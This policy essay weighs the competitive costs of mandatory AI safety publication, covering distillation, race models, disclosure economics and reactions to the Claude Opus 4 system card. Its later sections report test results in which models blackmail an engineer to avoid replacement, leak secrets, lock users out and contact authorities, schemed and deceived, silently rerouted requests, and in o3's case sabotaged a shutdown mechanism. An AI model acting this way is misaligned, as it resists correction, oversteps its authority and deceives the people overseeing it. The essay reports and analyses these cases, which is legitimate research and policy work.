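| Paper with data and code | $5 million | 6 | 90% | $27 million |
| Demonstration of a failure | $0.1 million | 6 | 100% | $0.6 million |

Real cases suggest what to put in each column. Parallel work on midtraining suggests that publication saves rivals only a few months. When OpenAI released its labels, the share conveyed was close to 100 per cent for mathematics. The InstructGPT paper conveyed less because readers still had to gather their own human judgements. Christiano and his critics disagreed largely about the number of months, since revealing RLHF gave away little if others would soon have developed it.

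The monthly value is much harder to estimate. Nobody in 2017 could have put a sensible price on a paper about simulated robots and Atari games. Most papers probably cost the company almost nothing to publish, while a few cost it a fortune. Suppose 49 papers out of 50 cost nothing and one costs $500 million. The average is then $10 million a paper, although no single paper costs close to that. A company can reasonably worry about the rare expensive paper even if publishing usually costs it little.

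The multiplication also assumes that half a method is worth half as much, which is often false. A paper may help nobody because it omits the one setting that makes the method work. Or a single sentence may give away most of the advantage by revealing that an approach works and is worth a team's time. The multiplication also leaves out what the publisher gains from others' later work. OpenAI, for example, can use the cheaper labelling techniques that outsiders have since developed.

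A more serious problem is that these cases probably understate how much a mandate would hurt the companies it applied to. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish RLHF, constitutional AI and process supervision, presumably because they expected to lose little or to gain something in return. A mandate would make a difference only for papers that companies would otherwise withhold. Companies withhold some of these out of embarrassment or lack of time, but others must be the ones that would help a competitor most.

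### When wide adoption is the point

Advocates of publication can reply that safety research succeeds if every company copies a method that makes AI safer. The researchers have hoped for this too. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance from making a model safer, and they welcomed the low tax on RLHF. Lightman and colleagues found that their safer method also got more answers right, which they called a negative tax, and thought this might encourage adoption.

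The reply works well for a safety method that makes a product worse. A monitor might make it harder to misuse a model for building weapons but slow every answer slightly. A rival that installed it would also get a slower product, so the publisher would lose no advantage. The publisher would even benefit if the monitor made a disaster at the other company less likely, because the public and the government would probably blame the whole industry for one. The objection therefore has almost no force in this case. Unfortunately, the rival also has little reason to install the monitor, and a duty to publish would not make it do so.

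If a method has a negative tax, competitors will adopt it eagerly, and each one that does reduces the publisher's advantage. The methods most likely to spread without compulsion are therefore often the ones a company loses most by publishing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe a related difficulty they call "Safety-Capability Entanglement", in which sharing some safety advances also spreads capabilities. They also expect companies to free-ride on one another's safety work, as in the example of the two equally matched labs. Free-riding is a reason to want the research shared, but also to expect less research from companies that get nothing back.

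A legislator may still decide that the public gain justifies a company's loss, as legislators do whenever they require an expensive safety feature, but the loss is still real. The public gain also depends on rivals adopting the part of the method that makes models safer. The medical system with Kimi as its judge uses AI feedback without any of Anthropic's principles about harm, and a chatbot company could do the same. The publisher would then have helped a competitor without making anyone safer.

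*On closed-door AI safety research* raises another commercial motive for secrecy. If governments tightened their rules, a lab with private safety methods could comply first and win customers while its competitors caught up. Even a method with a high tax would then be worth keeping secret. Mandatory publication would take away this advantage. The loss would be real, but it deserves little sympathy from legislators, who would tighten the rules to get every company to comply.

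## What do test results and incident reports reveal about the developer?

Competitors learned from OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI had an unreleased model, and something about how well its agents could hack, even though the summary contained no method they could copy. Test results and incident reports can leak such information even when researchers leave out every method. The leaks that matter most to a rival are details of how the company trains its models, which experiments failed, what its models write while reasoning, and what its unreleased models can do.

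### Training data, computing power and pipelines

Researchers who explain why a model misbehaves usually have to describe part of how the company trained it. In the invented coding study, the model misbehaved because the last stage of training rewarded finished work. A fuller report might add that the problem appeared after 200,000 practice tasks and 40,000 hours of chip time. If an hour costs $2.50, a rival's research manager can work out how much training to run before looking for the effect, and that it would cost about $100,000. That information is useful to a company with similar models and plenty of chips, but a start-up with neither could do little with it.

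Companies also use their own models to write code, generate training data and run experiments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company would reveal by describing this work. Competitors might learn where in the training pipeline it uses a model, and might discover uses they had not considered. The share of computing power that a company reserves for internal use of its models would reveal its research strategy. If that share rose from 10 to 40 per cent in three months, rivals would conclude that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to justify serving fewer customers.

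General descriptions reveal much less. OpenAI has said publicly that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. This tells a competitor that the idea works, but the competitor still has to build the system.

### Dead ends

Suppose the team in the coding study tried four other remedies before it corrected the reward, and each took three weeks and $200,000 of computing. A rival that would have tried the same four saves 12 weeks and $800,000 by reading about them, while one that would have corrected the reward first saves nothing. Publishing the failures mainly helps teams working on the same problem at the same time. Even they risk discarding a remedy that would have worked for them, because it may have failed at the first lab for reasons specific to that lab's models.

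Like the backdoor experiments, some warnings help only a rival's safety work. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The company hoped to read the model's private reasoning for signs of manipulation. This works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train that reasoning to follow policy or please users. A competitor that heeds the warning keeps a way of monitoring its model, but customers won't notice any difference.

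Information about a failed attempt to improve a product is more useful to competitors. If a safety paper reports that a cheaper form of training made a model cheat, every lab considering it can avoid spending money on it. Safety papers probably contain fewer of these results than a company's other internal reports do.

### Reasoning traces and distillation

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Competitors can use traces for distillation. They send a stronger model many questions, save what it writes, and train their own model to imitate it. A trace is often more useful for this than the answer alone because it shows the intermediate steps.

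*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on questions and answers alone with training it on traces from models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model got under 1 per cent right before training, 3 per cent after training on questions and answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on traces. The advantage was much smaller on harder competition problems, where the model got 11 per cent right after training on answers and 12 to 16 per cent after training on traces. Traces therefore helped a weak model do easy work but left it far short of a frontier model.

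OpenAI anticipated the problem in 2024, when it decided not to show users o1's raw reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the reasoning available for monitoring. Users saw a model-written summary instead. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning, and objected to the loss of transparency. Summaries protect the developer only partly, because in the experiments with Llama the small model still learned something from them, though less than from full traces.

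In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 these Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models in millions of exchanges, partly through resellers who hide where requests come from. It also alleges that they extracted chains of thought. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened their development time.

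The agencies base that judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Reuters reported on the same question in November after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told the news agency that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each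 side has an interest in its answer. American labs also have an interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI has warned policymakers about distillation, and that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of competing open models.

One of Reuters' examples shows how little a competitor needs. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They did this even though OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning.

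### Could the excerpts in a safety paper matter?

A typical safety paper might quote 20 traces of about 1,000 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens. A distillation campaign of two billion tokens is 100,000 times larger. This comparison slightly exaggerates the safety of publishing traces, because a small, well-chosen set can be effective for training. *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025) describes a project that cut 59,000 examples to 1,000 good ones, and reports that models trained on 100,000 concise traces beat models trained on 800,000 long ones. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) also reports strong results from training a small model on 1,000 solutions to logic puzzles. Still, 20 traces are only 2 per cent of the smallest of these sets.

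The excerpts are also poorly suited to distillation. People who build distillation sets look for difficult problems with good solutions, whereas safety researchers quote passages in which a model plans to hide a bug or infers that it is being tested. Training a model on such passages would teach it to misbehave. A company that wants good solutions from a commercial model can buy access directly or through a reseller.

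The worry becomes reasonable when a developer has to release complete logs. If a lab tested an unreleased model on 3,000 programming problems and published every trace, competitors would get a useful training set that they couldn't buy. Under the European Code of Practice's minimum, forty tests would produce only 200 samples, and the public would not see them.

### A warning is also news of progress

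Developers release system cards with the models they describe, so a rival that doubts the test results can try the product the same day. Research on an unreleased model gives rivals earlier notice. Charnock and colleagues mention that competitors could learn of a new pre-training run, the long and expensive first stage of training, from details of a model's family well before release. A competitor could then lock customers into long contracts before the new model arrives and bring forward a launch of its own.

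Rivals who hear of a success also learn that success is possible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier economic model, by Choi, in which firms do not know how hard a problem is. In that model, one firm's early success always helps its opponent, because it suggests that the problem is easier than the opponent feared. A legal duty to publish would remove firms' choice about whether to disclose a success. The paper finds that when firms have that choice, one firm's success helps the other in this way only if it comes soon after the race begins.

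Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, applies similar reasoning to safety. In the paper's scenario, a lab can publish proof that its model is dangerous without including methods or performance figures. Outside defenders use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival uses it to guess how advanced the lab's project is, since advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, a lab with such a finding has a 70 per cent chance of being advanced, which is above the 60 per cent threshold at which the rival gains by speeding up.

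The rival learns less than this from voluntary warnings, because advanced labs have more to lose and keep quiet more often. In one version of the example, 18 per cent of the advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A warning then implies a 60 per cent chance that the lab is advanced. This leaves the rival undecided, and the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings. If the law forced every lab to publish, the chance would return to 70 per cent and the rival would speed up every time. Each warning in the example cuts the probability of an accident by three percentage points, and each decision to speed up adds four. A voluntary warning therefore lowers the probability by about 0.6 points on average, while a compulsory one raises it by one point.

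Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and if warnings prevented five points of risk instead of three, compulsory publication would be the better policy. But the example shows a drawback of publication that would remain even if papers left out their methods.

There is some evidence that labs watch each other this closely. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity. But the programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A clearer case is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid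 flow. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So a lab can react very fast to news of a rival's progress, even without a publication.

### How much faster would rivals go?

Some supporters of openness want labs to publish internal metrics, such as the test scores of their best unreleased models. They argue that rivals are already competing about as hard as they can, and that insiders and investors mostly know who is ahead. They add that a hostile government would find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while the US Congress did not know about it. Sceptics reply that the metrics would show rivals which line of research to follow and help them raise very large investments.

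How much a rival gains from these disclosures probably depends on the rival. A lab whose chips are all in use cannot speed up every project at once, but it can move chips between projects, as OpenAI apparently did for Navier–Stokes. A lab that is short of money may gain more, because it can use a credible figure from the market leader to persuade investors to fund the next stage.

A faster rival is a commercial problem for the publisher, and it becomes a safety problem if companies in a close race take fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's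 AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will overtake if the first amount is larger, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most *Δ*/*e*. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it can take every precaution.

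If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and take care, while weak teams cut corners on safety. A team that cuts corners then wins only if all the teams are weak. Once capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public. When *μ* is 4, so that capability matters more than cutting corners, the chances are 8 and 23 per cent.

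In this model, publication sometimes lowers the risk, as when *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, where making capabilities public reduces it from 78 to 67 per cent. The risk is lowest when teams do not know even their own capabilities, but that is unrealistic for a company that tests its AI systems every week.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when *m* is 20.

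Public information now has two opposite effects: states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. The harmful effect dominates only when small leads are very decisive. In the main example, the threshold is *m* = 6, at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that threshold, publishing capabilities makes the race safer.

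Both effects have historical examples. The United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was in a close race, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race of the same period, secrecy was the problem. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, American planners believed it, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it.

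Whether the model supports publication by AI companies depends on how decisive a small lead is. Several labs now sell competing AI models, and a company a few months behind still finds customers, which suggests a low *m*. Someone who expects the first lab with self-improving AI to stay ahead permanently would choose a high *m*.

Limited experimental evidence is less reassuring than the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which predicts that a rival who knows it is far behind will ease off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they were behind. The experimental race was short, and the finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

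These models concern news about capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), news that a rival has stopped has a different effect. As two firms advance a dangerous technology, they reach a point where each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain limit. If the news arrives too slowly, both may race on until disaster. But faster news can do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. A report that a lab halted a training run after a bad test might therefore slow a race that the test score alone would have intensified.

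### What labs could disclose about the models they use themselves

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up the most specific list of what to publish about models that companies use in their own research, whether or not they also sell them. Their questions cover capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, and they want answers every 90 days or whenever a company's use changes significantly. They would give priority to four:

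- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- broadly, how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safety measures apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the answer about capabilities would tell a competitor much about the race. The other answers would mostly describe supervision, which rivals can't sell, although a detailed account of a monitor could help someone evade it. The share of computing power that goes to internal models is on the longer list but not among the priorities. Charnock and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in that share could push rivals to race, and suggest publishing a rough figure or giving regulators the exact one in confidence. They also suggest a short delay before publishing details of a model's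 family.

They think greater transparency is unlikely to intensify the race much overall, because it also improves outside oversight. But better oversight would not stop a competitor from reacting to what it reads, so this optimism is better justified for the priority list than for the full list.

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a rival with similar models and enough chips to act on what it learns.

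| Disclosure | Use to a rival | Value to outside safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, settings and size of a run | High: it can copy choices and budget for them | Medium: helps trace the cause of a failure |
| Share of computing power used internally | Medium: shows research strategy | Medium: shows how fast AI is taking over research |
| Capabilities of an unreleased model | Medium to high until release, then low | High: gives defenders time to prepare |
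| Test results for a released model | Low: it can test the product itself | High: outsiders can check and compare them |
| Failed experiments | Low to medium: saves some time and computing | High: shows which safeguards not to rely on |
| Incident report | Low, unless it describes an unreleased model | High: shows how failures happen in practice |
| A few reasoning excerpts | Very low | High: lets readers judge a claim about misbehaviour |
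| Thousands of complete traces | High if it cannot get them elsewhere | Medium to high: allows independent reanalysis |
| Rules for monitoring and human review | Low, though attackers may use the details | High: shows whether anyone would notice a problem |

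## Is the most open developer punished for its openness?

Claude Opus 4 is the usual example of exposure, in which one company takes the blame for a flaw that its rivals' models share. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages.

### Blackmail and whistleblowing

In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model work as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model then read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values. The system card explains that the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model only two options,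 blackmail or acceptance, and that the model strongly preferred ethical methods such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Anthropic also reported that when a user appeared to be doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", it would frequently lock the user out of systems or email journalists and the police. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic blamed this largely on the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it said it had since mostly fixed, and concluded that the final model posed no major new risk.

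Headlines left out most of these qualifications. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is typical. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84 per cent figure and Apollo's finding in the same headline, although Apollo had tested only the early version. PC Gamer's article did warn that the blackmail figure needed context.

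The whistleblowing story did more damage among software developers, partly because of a post by one of Anthropic's own researchers. Sam Bowman wrote on X that the model would contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral". The post left out the special conditions of the test, and many readers thought it described the product. Bowman deleted it and explained that the behaviour was not a new feature and did not occur in normal use. VentureBeat had also called the behaviour a feature in *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press*, but later corrected the article. One software founder vowed never to give the model access to a computer. Another developer wrote that the statements made you "root a bit more" for OpenAI.

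That last remark is about as close as the public record comes to a customer favouring a rival because of a safety disclosure. But angry posts in launch week may not have led to lost sales, and nobody seems to have measured whether customers left.

### How much of the criticism was fair?

In the discussion below *On closed-door AI safety research*, one commenter was sad to see Anthropic "being punished for being the only organization openly publishing such research". Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present the whistleblowing as something it wanted. All cars sometimes fail to start, this commenter wrote, but a company that advertised cars that refuse to start when the parking meter runs out would deserve to be singled out. A third pointed out that the system card describes the behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes". The third commenter was right about Anthropic's position,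 but the ambiguity the second saw was real, because the same passage calls this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle".

Customers also had reasonable questions about using the model in their businesses. VentureBeat asked what conduct the model would consider immoral enough to act on, and whether it might pass a company's private data to the authorities without permission.

Some of Anthropic's defenders criticised it too. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for doing and reporting tests that others skipped, but objected that it had loosened its security standard nine days before launching the first model that needed it. Under the looser standard, the company's defences no longer had to stop an employee who already had access to the systems that process the model. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective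 Altruism Forum, one writer found it strange that Anthropic had not asked Apollo to test the final version, but thought companies that admit no risks were far worse.

These complaints were about Anthropic's actions, which critics knew about largely because Anthropic had published its security rules and Apollo's advice. A company that published neither would have avoided these complaints. That is a real disadvantage of openness, but legislators have little reason to protect companies from well-informed criticism.

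In a similar case in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would silently hand some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers protested and that Anthropic responded by improving its transparency. If Anthropic had left this out of the system card, it would probably have avoided the protest for a while, but those researchers would have received worse answers without knowing why.

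### The same test on other companies' models

According to thezvi, users reported within days of the launch that they had got OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to attempt the same kind of whistleblowing. The evidence on blackmail is more systematic. About a month after the system card, Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each of three situations.

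In the first case, the model had instructions to promote American interests, but the company's leaders were abandoning that aim, and a model with the opposite aim was due to replace it that day. In the second, the model had no special goal and was only going to be replaced. In both cases, it could blackmail an executive. In the third, nobody threatened to replace the model, but its goal conflicted with the company's, and a supposed rival firm that shared its goal asked for secret defence blueprints.

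| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
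| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

Without a threat or a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. A small addition to the prompt raised that model's blackmail rate in the first situation from zero to 12 per cent.

Claude was clearly not the only model to behave this way, so the complaint about unfair exposure is largely right. But Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate in the second situation and tied for the highest in the first, so a reader of the May headlines would have been correct to conclude that Claude was more prone to blackmail than OpenAI's models in these scenarios. On leaking secrets, Claude did much better than GPT-4.1 or either Gemini model.

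The comparison was also unfair to Claude in one respect, because Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of their own models misbehave and had not searched for scenarios that would make other developers' models behave at their worst. They acknowledged that such scenarios might exist. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its rivals had the same problem. It released its code, so others can at least check the results.

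Fortune (2025) did report the wider result, listing the rates for Claude, Gemini, GPT-4.1, Grok and DeepSeek together and describing the behaviour as typical of the industry's top models. A comparison can spread blame across developers, but this one came a month after the story about Claude. Later work has not produced a ranking either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) looked for similar failures in 14 models from six developers and warned that its figures could not rank the models.

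Anthropic has since published a remedy for the problem. On its alignment blog, the company reported that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas had cut the rate of such misbehaviour to zero. It could not easily have publicised this fix if it had hidden the blackmail result.

### What openness earns

Amodei believes that responsible conduct brings commercial rewards and that rivals copy it to get them, which he calls the "Race to the Top". The main example in the November 2026 essay is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

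This is plausible for a company competing for a small number of researchers who care about safety. But it is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, it gives no figures, and it covers much more than publication. Amodei concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, so a smaller lab that published an equally frank report might benefit less. The benefit also shrinks as the strategy succeeds, because a practice no longer attracts recruits once every employer has adopted it. And Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, which implies that the benefits did not always make up for the losses.

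Amodei told Fortune (2025) that "businesses value trust and reliability". Customers probably do, but they may not see a long list of failures as a sign of a trustworthy supplier, and the developers who objected to the whistleblowing clearly didn't.

The Future of Life Institute is one audience that rewards openness. For its Summer 2026 index, it asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

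| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− |

No company in the table has a better grade for information sharing than a company ranked above it. This is partly because information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score. The experts also worked mainly from public evidence, so they could give little credit for precautions that a company kept private. The institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Openness therefore raises a company's score in every area where it has good practices to disclose, and a secretive company with excellent safeguards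 might score badly.

Anthropic was criticized here too, despite its openness. The panel objected to its "questionable military engagements", and the institute urged it to restore the pause commitments it had weakened. It ranked first, but with only a C+. The index may influence legislators, journalists and some recruits, but nobody has shown that a high ranking wins customers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was beating OpenAI "at its own game". Any penalty Anthropic suffered for the Claude 4 system card was not ruinous.

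This does not show that openness helped. Customers may simply have liked the models, and Anthropic might have earned more with a less revealing system card. Success may also explain the openness, because a prosperous company can more easily withstand a week of bad headlines. We can't tell which explanation is right from one company's results. A useful comparison would need two labs with similar products and different disclosure habits, but the most open labs in the index also make many of the strongest models.

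Some critics doubt that there is a penalty. According to CBS News, people in Silicon Valley have accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to improve Anthropic's reputation and business, though Amodei says his concerns are genuine. Karpf accepts that they are, but argues that Amodei favours regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage by requiring everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If Karpf is right, a duty to report test results would burden the most open company least, the opposite of what the competitive disadvantage objection predicts.

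### When silence counts as bad news

According to a well-known economic argument, an honest seller with a good product has little to fear from silent rivals. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that buyers should treat silence as bad news, and that if they do, nearly every seller will disclose. Suppose five labs have safety scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Customers know the scores but not which lab has which. A lab can prove its score for free and cannot lie about it. Customers value a lab that discloses at its true score, and each silent lab at the average score of the silent ones.

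If all five labs keep quiet, customers value each at 6, their average score. The lab that scores 10 can do better by disclosing. The other four then average 5, so the lab that scores 8 discloses too. The remaining three average 4, so the lab that scores 6 discloses, which leaves two labs with an average of 3, so the lab that scores 4 also discloses. The last lab gains nothing by disclosing, because customers can work out that it scores 2.

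Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the sequence stops early if disclosure is costly, for example because it gives competitors useful information. Suppose disclosure costs 3.5. The top lab still discloses, because 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, which is more than 6. The lab that scores 8 stays silent, because it would end up with 4.5 by disclosing and can have 5 by staying silent with the others. The three weaker labs have even less reason to disclose. Customers value all four at 5, which overrates the two worst labs and makes the second-best look no safer than the worst. With these scores, a cost between 2 and 3 would silence three labs, and a cost above 4 would silence all five.

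In 2025, openness seemed to put a developer at a disadvantage. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, feared that the reaction to Claude would make other companies less forthcoming. In March and April, before the Claude 4 story, OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. The backlash therefore cannot have caused either decision. Silence did not fully protect OpenAI. In the same month as the Claude 4 story, Palisade Research, an outside group, announced that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even after researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

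Two assumptions in Grossman and Milgrom's model fit AI companies badly. The first is that customers know the silent lab has a score to hide. A lab that never tested for blackmail has no result, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a lab that found a rate of 90 per cent and withheld it. The second is that customers can interpret the results they see. In the example a 10 is obviously good, but a safety team that searches harder tends to find more failures, so a careful lab may publish the most alarming report. Thezvi quotes David Manheim's comparison with a car company that is the only one to count the people its cars kill. That company would look extremely unsafe, though it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

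The index panel is closer to the buyers in the theory, because its members know what a safety programme should contain and mark companies down for what is missing. Most people who read that a chatbot had attempted blackmail were not checking for missing information in this way.

### Would comparable reports reduce the penalty?

Suppose a law made all five labs disclose, at a cost of 3.5 each. The top lab would still end up with 6.5. The others, each worth 5 while silent, would fall to 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so the top lab's lead over its nearest rival would grow from 1.5 to 2. The lab scoring 8 would lose 0.5 even though customers had been underrating it, which may help explain why a fairly safe company might oppose the rule.

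Suppose that 3 of the 3.5 came from headlines that treat a common flaw as one company's scandal, and that these headlines disappear when readers can see everyone's results. Disclosure then lowers each lab's total by only 0.5, and the labs end up with 9.5, 7.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The best three are all better off than when only the top lab disclosed. How much of the real penalty would disappear this way is unknown. Coverage of Anthropic's 16-model test suggests that some of it would, because journalists printed the other companies' figures when they had them.

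Comparable reports would not help a lab whose model really is worse. In the test with only the threat of replacement, a table published on the first day would have shown Claude at 86 per cent and GPT-4.1 at about zero. Anthropic would have looked worse than OpenAI, but customers would have learned something useful.

A duty to publish research would not by itself make labs' reports comparable either. Each lab would publish the studies it had chosen to do, so readers would get more material from the labs that already disclose the most but still have nothing to compare it with. To get comparable results, legislators would also have to require common tests, ideally ones not tuned to any one company's models.

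## Would one rule for all developers remove the disadvantage?

A lab that publishes alone helps its rivals and gets nothing from them. A uniform publication rule, which binds every frontier developer on the same terms, would also let the lab read its rivals' findings. Supporters of a mandate can therefore describe secrecy as a collective-action problem that a rule would solve. This reply works well for labs that have done similar amounts of research, but a lab that has done much more than its rivals could still lose under the rule unless somebody compensated it.

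### Two equal labs

Suppose labs A and B have done equally valuable safety research. A lab that publishes its work gains 2 in reputation and loses 6 in lead. A lab that reads the other's work gains 7. These numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units. B can gain more from reading A's work than A loses in lead by publishing it, because part of B's gain, such as the experiments it no longer has to run, is not a loss to A.

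| | B stays silent | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 0, B 0 | A 7, B −4 |
| A publishes | A −4, B 7 | A 3, B 3 |

If B stays silent, A gets 0 by also staying silent and −4 by publishing. If B publishes, A gets 7 by staying silent and 3 by publishing. Silence is better for A by 4 in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both labs stay silent and get 0. A rule that makes both publish would give each lab 3, so a manager could sensibly lobby for the rule while refusing to publish without it.

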